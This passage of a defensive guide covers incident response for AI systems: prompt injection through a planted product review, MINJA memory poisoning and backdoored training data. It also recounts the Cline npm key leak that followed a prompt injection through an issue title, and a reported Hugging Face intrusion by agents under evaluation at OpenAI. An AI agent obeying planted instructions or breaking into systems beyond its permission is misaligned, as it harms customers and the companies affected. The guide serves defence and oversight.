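In the kettle case, the attacker is the person who posted the review, not the customer who asks about a kettle. Two of the quickest actions, ending the customer's session and suspending the customer's account, would annoy an innocent person and leave the review in place. It would be better to suspend the account that posted the review.

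A filter that blocks listed words stops only the wording that someone has thought of. If the shop blocks the word "refund" in reviews, it will hide honest complaints about refunds, and the attacker can write "return the customer's money" instead. Microsoft regards such lists as necessary in an emergency but hopeless as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt.

Disabling the refund tool works however the attack is worded, but employees must then process the refunds themselves. If the assistant normally handles 400 refunds a day and an employee needs four minutes for each, the shop needs about 27 extra hours of work a day, or between three and four more people. A team that has worked this out in advance will hesitate less before disabling the tool.

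### Matching the action to the system

CoSAI recommends different containment actions for five kinds of system.

| System | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | Check inputs, filter content, lower the temperature |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation histories |
| Retrieval system | Quarantine data sources, check what the system retrieves |
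| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are as narrow as possible |
| Agent with retrieval | Combine these actions, with attention to the interfaces between components |

The shop's assistant is an agent with retrieval. Quarantining the review stops this attack, while disabling the refund tool also stops refunds triggered by other reviews that nobody has found yet. The shop needs both measures until it has searched the rest of the reviews. The assistant keeps nothing after a conversation ends, so it has no long-term memory to reset.

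Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, is the least reliable of these recommendations. It may eliminate a rare harmful answer, but if the harmful answer is the most likely one, the model will give it nearly every time. Responders should test the change on the actual attack before relying on it.

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection also bases the recommended action on where the injected text came from. If a user typed it, the playbook recommends suspending the session. If it came from a retrieved web page, the recommended action is to filter or re-rank the retrieved documents, and if it was in the agent's own configuration, to take the agent offline. The retrieval branch would not protect the shop well enough, because it leaves the refund tool running while people look for other reviews.

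### Copying the evidence first

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. Microsoft puts containment before investigation and then runs the two in parallel. These recommendations conflict only when a containment action destroys evidence. The shop should first write down the current refund limit and set it to zero, because this takes seconds and erases nothing but the old limit. It should then copy the reviews, the search index and the current configuration before it hides or deletes anything.

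Resetting an assistant's memory destroys evidence of the attack. If an attacker saved a false record there and the log has no copy, nobody can find out afterwards what it contained or whether the attacker saved others. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no special access plants false records in an agent's memory by asking ordinary-looking questions. In one scenario, a shopping assistant later gives manipulated recommendations to unrelated customers. CoSAI's playbook for this attack is to block access to the affected part of the memory, have analysts examine it, and only then delete or relabel the records.

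Rebuilding a search index destroys different evidence. A retrieval system usually converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index finds documents whose embeddings are close to the question's. The rebuilt index may use newer embedding software or split the documents at different points. The kettle review might then rank tenth instead of second for the same question, and the analyst could no longer test which other questions would have retrieved it.

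Copying can also take too long. A 400 GB file of model weights takes nearly seven minutes to copy at 1 GB per second. Weights don't normally change while a model is answering questions, so the team can often compare the file's hash with that of an archived copy instead. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the weights, so a full copy is worth the delay.

For each copy, the team should record its hash, who made it and when, and everyone who has handled it since. This record, called the chain of custody, matters if the case reaches a court or an insurer. Sometimes a destructive action is the only way to stop serious harm, such as when a false memory is making an assistant send out customers' addresses and nobody can disable its email tool. In that case, the team should reset the memory at once and record what data the reset destroyed.

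### Turning a playbook into software

A playbook can start as a page of instructions for an analyst. To run it as software, the team has to specify the trigger, the conditions for each branch, the actions, the points where it waits for a person or a slow system, and the steps for undoing each action. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) products run such playbooks by sending commands to an organisation's other systems.

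Most SOAR products have their own formats, so a playbook written for one may not run on another. CACAO, an open format whose version 2.0 dates from November 2023, is meant to solve this problem. According to its maintaining committee's page, OASIS's *Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) for Cyber Security TC*, organisations can use the format to write machine-readable playbooks, sign them digitally and share them. The signature is important because a playbook can shut down services, and an attacker who altered one unnoticed could use it to do so.

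A CACAO workflow consists of steps. An "action" step runs commands or gives a person a task, and a "playbook-action" step calls another playbook. "Parallel" steps run several branches at once, "if" and "switch" steps choose a branch, and "while" steps repeat. The following outline of a playbook for the shop uses these types.

```text
start       An alert reports a refund that the customer did not request.
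1  if       Does a retrieved review contain an instruction to the assistant?
              no  -> send the alert to the ordinary queue, then end
              yes -> step 2
2  action   Save the current refund limit, then set it to zero.
3  action   Copy the request record, the reviews and the search index.
              failed, or not done in 5 minutes -> tell the analyst, then step 4
4  action   Hide the suspicious reviews from the assistant.
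5  action   Ask the analyst on duty whether a review caused the refund.
              Wait up to 30 minutes.
6  switch   yes       -> open an incident and keep both blocks
            no        -> undo: show the reviews again, restore the saved limit
            no answer -> keep both blocks and call the SOC manager
7  action   Log each action, its time and its result.
end
```

Step 3 might look like this in CACAO's JSON, with readable names in place of the long identifiers the format requires. The program "save-evidence" is invented. The software fills in the trace ID from the alert.

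```json
"action--copy-evidence": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Copy the evidence",
  "timeout": 300000,
  "commands": [
    {"type": "bash", "command": "save-evidence __trace_id__:value"}
  ],
  "on_success": "action--hide-reviews",
  "on_failure": "action--tell-analyst"
}
```

The timeout is in milliseconds. Without it, a full disk could stop the playbook at step 3 and leave the review visible.

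CACAO has no step type for undoing an action, so the playbook has to reverse it with ordinary steps, which are easy to get wrong. Suppose two alerts arrive a minute apart, and each starts a run of the playbook. The first run saves the refund limit of £100 and sets it to zero. The second run then saves zero as the "current" limit, and if it finishes last, its undo step leaves refunds switched off. The playbook should check whether the same block is already in place and, if so, keep the first saved value.

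CoSAI's six sample playbooks are useful as outlines, but most would need rewriting before they could run. Only the one for detecting poisoned training data declares a CACAO version. The other five contain "decision" steps and have the type "incident-response", neither of which appears in CoSAI's own lists of what the format allows, so software that enforces the format would probably reject them.

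The SOAR product's account also needs limited permissions, because it can hide documents, change payment settings and lock out users. The shop's playbook stops refunds for every customer after a single alert. Whether software should do that without a person's approval is a separate decision.

### When one company supplies the model and another deploys it

Many organisations rent their model from a supplier. CoSAI makes the supplier responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training, the servers it runs on and its standard safeguards. The deployer is responsible for the prompts and other material it gives the model, for filtering within its application, for compliance and for detecting incidents.

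A shop that rents its model can still take every action needed to respond to the kettle attack. It can hide the review, rewrite the system prompt, disable the refund tool and revoke its own keys. The supplier cannot delete a review from the shop's database or reverse a refund. If the model itself has a backdoor, however, only the supplier can retrain it. The shop can only switch to another model, restrict what the model's answers can trigger, or return to an earlier version if the supplier still offers it.

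The supplier can also act without the shop. It might block an attacker across all its customers, which helps everyone. If the attacker's traffic is coming through the shop's account, the supplier might also suspend the shop's access, taking the assistant offline at a time the shop did not choose.

CoSAI advises settling these responsibilities in the contract. The shop would want a contact who answers at night, a promise to preserve logs on request, notice of changes to the model and a minimum period for keeping old versions available. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, the shop has to ask it to preserve them before then, even if the shop is still unsure what happened.

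### Removing the cause

The shop can easily delete the kettle review from the website, but copies may remain in the search index, stored answers and chat records set aside for training. The shop has to remove those too. That ends this attack, but the assistant can still act on instructions in other reviews.

The more important repair is to the assistant's permissions. The shop could change the payment system so that it pays a refund only if the customer has submitted a refund form, which the assistant cannot fill in. A planted review may still make the model request a refund, but the payment system will reject the request however persuasive the review is. The shop can also rewrite the system prompt to tell the model to ignore instructions in reviews, which is worth doing but only makes the failure rarer.

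Poisoned training data takes longer to deal with. Suppose a dishonest seller began supplying false examples to the shop's fraud detector on 1 September, and the shop trained new versions in mid-August, mid-September and mid-October. Only the August version is clean. The shop can return to it the same day but will miss kinds of fraud that the later versions learned to catch, so employees may have to check more orders by hand.

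Meanwhile the shop removes the seller's examples and trains a replacement. It should start from the August version or from scratch. Training the October version further on clean data would be quicker, but a backdoor can survive that. Before the new version goes into service, the shop should compare it with the August version on ordinary orders and separately on the dishonest seller's orders, because a model that has improved on average could still approve that seller's frauds.

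### Testing a fix when outputs vary

A programmer can test the new payment rule by submitting refunds with and without a form. The new system prompt needs repeated trials, because the planted review worked only about one time in twenty before the repair.

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent attacks against a copy of the assistant with a dummy refund tool, and none succeeds. The shop can then be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. (If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of all 300 attacks failing would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent.) To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the shop would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

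A rate just under 1 per cent may still be too high. If the model reads such a review in 220 conversations, as it did in the kettle case, the shop should expect about two bad refunds. Two failures might be tolerable when each refund is at most £100, but not when the assistant can send out medical records.

The shop should run the same test on the unrepaired assistant, where about 15 of the 300 attacks should succeed. If none does, the test is faulty and can't show whether the repair worked. If 15 succeed before the repair and none afterwards, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because at the old rate 300 straight failures would happen about once in five million tests.

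The result applies only to the attacks that the shop tested. Running the kettle review 300 times shows only how the assistant responds to that review. To learn about planted reviews in general, the testers need to vary the wording, the product, the language and the position of the instruction in the text. Running 30 wordings ten times each is weaker evidence than the total of 300 runs suggests, because whether an attack works may depend mostly on its wording. If none of the 30 wordings succeeds, up to about 10 per cent of similar wordings could still work. Even a large and varied set includes only attacks that the testers thought of, while an attacker can keep trying until something works.

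If one attack in 300 succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. If testers then adjust the prompt until that attack fails, a clean run on the same 300 texts would be misleading, because they have fitted the prompt to the test. The shop should therefore keep a second set of attacks that nobody uses while working on the repair. It should also fix the number of attempts in advance, since a tester who stops after a lucky streak will report rates that are too low.

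The test set also needs harmless requests, because an assistant that refuses to discuss refunds at all would pass every attack test but would be no help to customers who want a refund for a broken toaster.

### Bringing the service back in stages

CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually, with written criteria for each stage, extra monitoring and leadership approval at key points. The shop could first let the assistant answer questions while employees handle every refund. Next, the assistant could prepare refunds for an employee to approve. The shop could then allow automatic refunds of up to £20 in 5 per cent of conversations, and raise the share and the limit after a week without an unrequested refund. After any unrequested refund, the shop would return the assistant to the previous stage.

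A week without incidents does not prove that the repair worked, because the refunds would also stop if the shop had removed every planted review. To test the repair, the shop could keep feeding new planted reviews to the isolated copy each day, using the same model version and settings as the live service.

The 11 customers who received money they had not asked for also need an explanation. The shop may decide that recovering at most £1,100 is not worth the ill will, but it should still correct their order records so that a later complaint doesn't look like a request for a second refund.

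### Cline: the wrong key

Cline makes an AI coding assistant. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives this timeline, in Pacific time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline sets up an automated process in which the model Claude reads problem reports from the public and can run commands |
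| 1 January 2026 | Security researcher Adnan Khan reports privately that the title of a problem report could carry a prompt injection |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the finding. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the process and starts replacing its keys, but it deletes the wrong npm key |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Someone uses the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0, which also installs a separate program, OpenClaw |
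| 17 February, by 11:23 a.m. | Cline has published a clean version, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the right key |

The process that read the reports had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the first process could plant files in the cache for the second to load, and so get the publishing keys.

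Removing the vulnerable process blocked that route of attack, but an attacker might already have copied the key, so Cline tried to revoke it the same day. Cline then checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the exposed key was not listed there. The key worked for another eight days. Cline now requires staff to check the credential itself, for example by testing that it no longer works.

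LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog post by grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package several times. Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. Grith.ai stresses that OpenClaw is an AI agent with full access to the system and that users had not agreed to install it. Cline was lucky in any case, because the attacker could have used the same key to publish malicious software.

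Cline checked every release since 21 December in all four of its distribution channels to find out whether the attacker had done anything else. For npm, it compared each package file by file with the source code. It found no other unauthorised release. The check was possible because Cline could work out what each release should have contained, which is harder to do for a model's outputs.

### Hugging Face: containment without knowing the attacker

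In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, starting with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The agents then obtained credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers roughly 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, most of them on a single day, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last action came after the security team had cut network access. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the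 July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting what an intruder left behind, but after an intrusion this deep nobody can be sure they have found everything. The company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

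None of this required knowing who the attacker was. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved, and later contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the two companies had been in contact during the weekend, OpenAI might have been able to stop the agents from its own side.

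Hugging Face first tried to use commercial language models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own servers also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that organisations choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident.

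These are the affected company's own findings. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but as of 16 July it had not finished assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

### The review and the list of fixes

CoSAI recommends that all teams involved in the response hold a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. They establish the timeline, look for the root cause and judge how well detection, containment and recovery worked. The review should be blameless, with participants looking for weaknesses in systems and procedures instead of someone to punish, because people who expect punishment leave their mistakes out of the timeline.

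Cline's account shows the value of this approach. Cline asked why the employee who deleted the wrong key believed the job was done. This led to the misleading management page, and so to a better check for whoever does the job next. Stopping at the employee's mistake would have led to a warning and perhaps some training. The account is less thorough about the private report of 1 January. Cline acknowledges that nobody addressed the report for more than five weeks and is setting up a formal process with deadlines, but does not explain what happened to it.

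In a blameless review, the shop would ask why the rejected refunds had not triggered an alert, and why nobody had to look at them before raising the limit on 2 November.

Each fix then needs an owner, a deadline and a test for whether it is finished. "Improve monitoring" is too vague to test. The shop could instead write "Alert the SOC within five minutes when the payment system rejects a refund that the customer did not request", then trigger such a rejection and time the alert. Cline lists the changes it has made separately from those still in progress, so readers can see, for instance, that its outside security audit was not yet complete. The shop should keep reporting overdue fixes to a senior manager until someone completes them or the manager accepts the risk in writing.

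Some fixes can stop working after the shop has marked them complete. A new model version may follow instructions in a planted review even if the old version did not, so the shop should repeat its 300 attacks whenever the model, the system prompt or the assistant's tools change.

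## Which automated responses need a person's approval

Under the shop's playbook, the software sets the refund limit to zero after one alert and one quick check, and an analyst then judges whether a review caused the refund. The shop could instead leave refunds running until the analyst answers. If the software blocks refunds first, a false alarm stops honest customers from getting their money back, but waiting gives the planted review more time to trigger refunds that nobody requested.

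Closing an alert is an automated response too. When software wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the mistake is harder to notice than a wrongful suspension because no customer complains about it.

### Reasons to ask a person first

One argument for human review is that most alerts may be false. Only about one in twelve alerts from the shop's classifier was real, so software that acted on all of them would usually act against a harmless customer. That is a good reason not to respond drastically to a raw alert, but a mild response may still be acceptable, because a customer whose session ends by mistake can start another within a minute. The argument also weakens as detection improves. After the shop's second check, four in five alerts were real.

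An automated response made in error can do more damage than the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that badly configured response software may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the users or systems involved and disrupt the service. An organisation can reduce this harm without adding a reviewer, for example by blocking one session instead of the whole service or by giving each block a time limit. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, and give the example of an emergency workaround that someone must remove within hours.

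Attackers can also trigger a response on purpose. Suppose the playbook stopped automatic refunds whenever a new review contained an instruction to the assistant. An attacker could post one such review an hour, and if an analyst took 30 minutes to clear each alert, customers would have no automatic refunds for half the day. Better detection would not help, because every alert would be correct. A login system that locks an account after several wrong passwords has the same weakness, since anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out.

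Prior approval prevents this only if the analyst sees that the response would do more harm than the attack. Narrowing the response is more reliable. The software can hide the review but stop refunds only if an unrequested refund has gone out. The shop can also limit how many times a day the playbook may stop refunds without a manager's approval.

Some actions, such as resetting an assistant's memory, destroy evidence. Software can often copy the evidence first and check that the copy is complete, as a careful reviewer would. It needs a person's approval only when the copy fails or would take too long.

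Someone has to be accountable for automated responses, but that does not require a person to approve each one. A manager who approves a playbook in advance can be accountable for everything it does if they understand what it can do and can switch it off. An analyst who approves hundreds of actions a day may be accountable in name only, because tired reviewers tend to approve by habit.

### The argument from speed

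The main argument against waiting for approval is that attacks can run at machine speed. The Australian Signals Directorate says one benefit of SOAR is that automated responses can match the pace of attackers who use automated techniques. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) gives the example of ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files and demands payment. If containment is delayed by even a few minutes, the ransomware may have enough time to encrypt systems or spread.

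In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents took most of their roughly 17,600 actions on a single day, an average of at least six a minute. If a responder had needed half an hour to approve a block that day, the agents would have taken about 180 more actions in the meantime.

A fast response helps only while the damage is still growing, so it is no use against a theft that ended weeks ago. Speed also matters more for stopping an attack than for cleaning up after it. Software may need to cut off an intruder at once, but a person can decide later whether to delete the intruder's files. Some of the delay in getting approval comes from poor arrangements, such as sending requests to a mailbox that nobody reads at night.

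### Four types of review

| Type | When a person looks | Possible use in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action | Taking the assistant offline | The attack continues during the wait |
| Review after the fact | Within a set time after every action | Suspending refunds | A wrongful action does harm until the review |
| Sampling | Later, for a random share of actions | Ending sessions | Most individual mistakes stand |
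| Appeals | When an affected person objects | Suspending accounts | Only mistakes that someone notices and contests come to light |

An automated response that a person reviews afterward needs a default for when nobody answers in time. The default in the shop's playbook is to keep refunds off and call the SOC manager, which makes sense because the attack might resume. If the response suspended only one customer and little money is at stake, the shop might prefer to lift the suspension automatically.

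An analyst can estimate how often the software is wrong by checking a random sample of its responses. If it ends 1,000 sessions a day and the analyst finds no mistakes in a random 100, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent were mistakes. That could still be nearly 30 customers a day, which is tolerable when the software ends sessions but not when it closes accounts.

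Appeals take the shop little work because the people affected find the mistakes. But appeals don't reveal missed attacks, so the shop should also include automatically closed alerts in its samples.

### When to act without waiting

A short calculation shows when acting at once is better than waiting for approval. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the cost of a wrongful action and *L* the loss that the shop avoids by not waiting. If the software acts at once, it does harm only when the alert is false. If it waits, the shop loses money only when the alert is real. The expected costs are:

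- acting at once: (1 − p) × C
- waiting: p × L

Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p) × C < p × L, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The amounts below are invented.

| Action | C | L | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | £5 | £500 | 1% |
| Set the refund limit to zero | £200 | £1,000 | 17% |
| Take the service offline | £50,000 | £20,000 | 71% |

A raw alert from the shop's classifier has an 8 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify ending a session but not stopping refunds. An alert that has also passed the second check has an 80 per cent chance, which is enough to justify all three actions.

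The difference is small for taking the service offline, though. At 80 per cent, acting has an expected cost of £10,000 and waiting £16,000. If a wrongful outage cost £100,000, acting would cost £20,000 and waiting would be better. Few organisations know such costs to within a factor of two, so the shop should ask a person whenever halving or doubling one of the estimates would change which option is cheaper.

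Slower approval does not change the threshold, C ÷ (C + L), when both costs grow in proportion to time. If approval takes an hour instead of 30 minutes, the attack runs for twice as long, but so does a wrongful outage that is waiting for someone to reverse it. The time of day can matter more. The shop has few customers at three in the morning, but a thief can copy data as fast as at noon. If a wrongful outage costs only £5,000 at that hour, the threshold falls from 71 to 20 per cent, so the same action could be automatic at night and need approval by day.

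The formula also covers provoked alerts, as long as the shop estimates *L* honestly. If an attacker plants a clumsy instruction that the assistant never obeys, the alert is real but waiting does almost no harm, so the threshold is close to 100 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly, which makes waiting look better than it is. It also requires a realistic value for *p*, which is best estimated from the share of past alerts of the same kind that turned out to be real.

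### A table for the shop

Analysts cannot estimate two costs during every alert, so the security team should do the calculation in advance and set fixed rules. This table uses confidence (the estimate of *p*), blast radius and reversibility.

| Effect of the action | Under 20% | 20% to 75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user or document, easy to undo (end a session, hide a review) | Act, then check a sample | Act, then check a sample | Act, then check a sample |
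| One user, hard to undo (erase a customer's saved notes) | Prior approval | Prior approval | Copy first, act, then review the same day |
| One function, easy to undo (suspend refunds) | Prior approval | Act, then review within 30 minutes | Act, then review within 30 minutes |
| Whole service, easy to undo (take the assistant offline) | Prior approval | Prior approval | Act only if the service's owner agreed in advance, then review at once |
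| Many users, hard to undo (erase every customer's saved notes) | Prior approval | Prior approval | Prior approval |

The shop's playbook belongs in the third row. It starts only when an unrequested refund coincides with an instruction in a retrieved review, so its alerts are probably about as reliable as those that pass the second check. The shop can reasonably keep stopping refunds first and asking the analyst within 30 minutes.

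An action should count as easy to undo if someone has undone it in an exercise within the time the review allows. Even then, undoing it may not repair the harm. A suspended account can be restored, but that doesn't help a customer who needed it to cancel an order that afternoon.

The last row has an exception for emergencies, such as a false memory that is making an assistant leak customers' addresses. The shop should write such exceptions down beforehand, so an analyst doesn't have to argue for one at night.

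### A simulated comparison

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Jérémy Canale, November 2026) compares human review with automatic containment in a simulated company network. The network is based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure and has 200 employees, 343 devices and about 420,000 logged events a day. Canale placed attacks among harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real fault. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model classified each as malicious, harmless or in need of review.

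The comparison covered 73 attacks over a day and a half. The detection software raised 114 alerts, of which 65 were real. Those 65 related to only 39 of the attacks, so the software had missed the other 34 before a person or a model judged any alerts.

Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software immediately isolated the affected user or machine if the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence. The software closed alerts that the model classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person.

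| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16 |
| Wrongful automatic actions a day | None | 2 |

Automation was about three times as fast and needed far less of the analysts' time, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks. The 17 attacks contained using the model's verdicts may have been the obvious ones, which a person might also have handled faster than average.

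Two of the 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity, so 87.5 per cent were correct. By the formula above, acting with that accuracy is worthwhile if a wrongful isolation does less than seven times the harm that isolation prevents when the alert is real. That could easily be true for one laptop, but not for a server that runs the whole shop.

Under a stricter policy, which required 95 per cent confidence, the software took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Over a day and a half, that is two wrongful actions instead of three. A difference of one is too little evidence that the higher threshold made the software safer.

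The share of automated actions that are wrongful would probably be much higher in a real company. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real organisation would face. If attacks were a tenth as common and harmless activity stayed the same, the software would take about 1.4 correct actions a day and still 2 wrongful ones, so most of its actions would be mistakes.

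### The attacks that disappear

The low number of contained attacks fits another result in the same study. When the model could close alerts freely, it removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for some of the attacks, so analysts would never have heard of them. Canale tested two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. In one version, a fixed rule let the smaller model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90 per cent and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9.

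| Who may close alerts | False alarms reaching analysts each day | Attacks lost, out of 39 detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-lite with the fixed rule | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |

The rule recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day. The improvement is worth the extra alarms, but losing 11 of 39 attacks is still a poor result.

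A fuller set of restrictions worked better. Canale improved the detection software and sent rare and severe signals, along with every alert that had a risk score of 0.9 or more, straight to analysts. Gemini 4 could close only the remaining alerts, and only at 90 per cent confidence. Over three simulated periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and the model missed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

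The model did not repeat that perfect score on three new simulated periods, which Canale generated after settling the design, and failed on 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The fixed rules still limited the effect of these failures, because most of the 128 detected attacks did not depend on the model. But the rules could not make up for attacks that the system did not detect. In the first three periods, the whole system found 88 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its detection rules, but only 17 per cent of other types.

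The model's stated confidence was a weak safeguard. Canale also trained a small model that could run on an organisation's own computers, and it gave 90 per cent confidence on every answer because its training examples always had that value. The confidence rule therefore never stopped the model from closing an alert, and after one round of training the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. Attackers can also influence such a model, so an organisation needs some limits that do not depend on the model's answers.

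Closing alerts needs stricter limits than ending sessions because a missed attack can cost far more than a review. If a five-minute review costs the shop £2.50 and a missed attack costs £1,000, closing an alert unread saves money only when the chance that it is real is below 2.50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.25 per cent. Of the shop's raw alerts, 8 per cent are real, more than thirty times that limit.

One of Canale's training experiments implied a very different limit. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person scored 0 if it was a false alarm and 0.5 if it was a real attack. Ignoring the smaller points for citing evidence, closing an alert with probability *p* of being real scores 1 − 2p on average, and sending it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40 per cent. Before this training, the model wrongly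 closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent in six runs. Canale describes the scoring only as a possible explanation, since a heavier penalty for closing attacks had mixed effects.

The study has a single author, and its comparison of containment policies comes from one simulated run. The simulated reviewers differ in how long they take, but the description mentions no mistakes by them. If they make none, the results overstate how well human review works. The simulation also supplies complete logs, which few companies have. Most of its attacks target conventional infrastructure through stolen sessions, unknown programs or misused privileges, although some involve the theft of model weights. The study is good evidence that a fast automatic response can hide lost attacks, but its exact numbers would not apply to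 a shop assistant that reads planted reviews.

### Software that asks when it is unsure

An alternative to stated confidence is to check whether a model agrees with itself. Hammar and colleagues describe a planner that has a language model propose several response actions and predict, for each one, how long the rest of the recovery would take. It then calculates

consistency = exp(−(β ÷ N) × the sum of (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

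where *N* is the number of proposals, *Tᵢ* the predicted time after proposal *i*, *T̄* the average prediction and *β* a constant that sets how heavily disagreement counts. The result lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 minutes give about 0.94, while predictions of 5, 10 and 30 minutes give almost 0. Above a chosen threshold, the planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it tests the action on a copy of the system or asks an expert, adds the answer to the model's instructions and tries again.

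The threshold guarantees a mathematical limit on how often a useless action, meaning one that does not shorten the expected recovery, gets through. An organisation collects past cases in which the planner would have chosen such an action, then sets the threshold so that at most, say, 5 per cent get through. A 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 past cases, because with fewer the planner would never act. On four public datasets, the method shortened recovery by up to 30 per cent compared with using leading models of the time alone, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

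The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and attackers have good reason to try something different. A model can also be consistently wrong. A short recovery time does not mean an action is harmless, since taking the whole shop offline might end an attack fastest. Hammar and colleagues allow for extra constraints, such as keeping the service available. The shop could use the method to decide when to call an analyst, but it should keep its own table as the outer limit.

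### Legal duties and recommendations

The clearest legal duty concerns the design of certain AI systems, not the security team's response. The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

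The Article requires advance human approval of actions only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric features. With these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not govern whether software may suspend its refunds. Article 14 is in the same section of the Act as the logging duty in Article 12, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws may matter sooner. For example, EU data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lawyer should check whether this restriction applies before the shop lets software close customers' accounts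 permanently.

NIST's guide uses an "R" to mark what an organisation should do and a "C" to mark what it should consider. Nelson and colleagues give a "C" to automating some containment, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, and to authorising outside companies, such as internet providers, to contain certain attacks automatically. They give an "R" to letting incident handlers choose and carry out containment actions by hand, instead of or in addition to automation. The guide therefore supports automation but treats the ability to act manually as more important. It does not list actions that need prior approval, but it notes that most incident response policies name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

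*Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and other partners, gives generic advice that each organisation should adapt. The Directorate wants security specialists to decide which parts of a response to automate, developers to work out the effect on the organisation's own products, and legal or compliance experts to assess the risks. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team or an established system for analysing logs. An organisation that has just begun to log its assistant's tool calls should therefore start with alerts and manual containment.

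In CoSAI's example table of responsibilities, which organisations can adapt, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, a machine-learning engineer does the work, lawyers advise and communications staff are told. The table does not require the commander to approve each shutdown beforehand. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection calls for suspending the session or taking the agent offline first, with a review afterwards. The table and the playbook are compatible if the commander approves the playbook in advance and remains accountable for the actions taken under it.

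### Custom: bans and appeals

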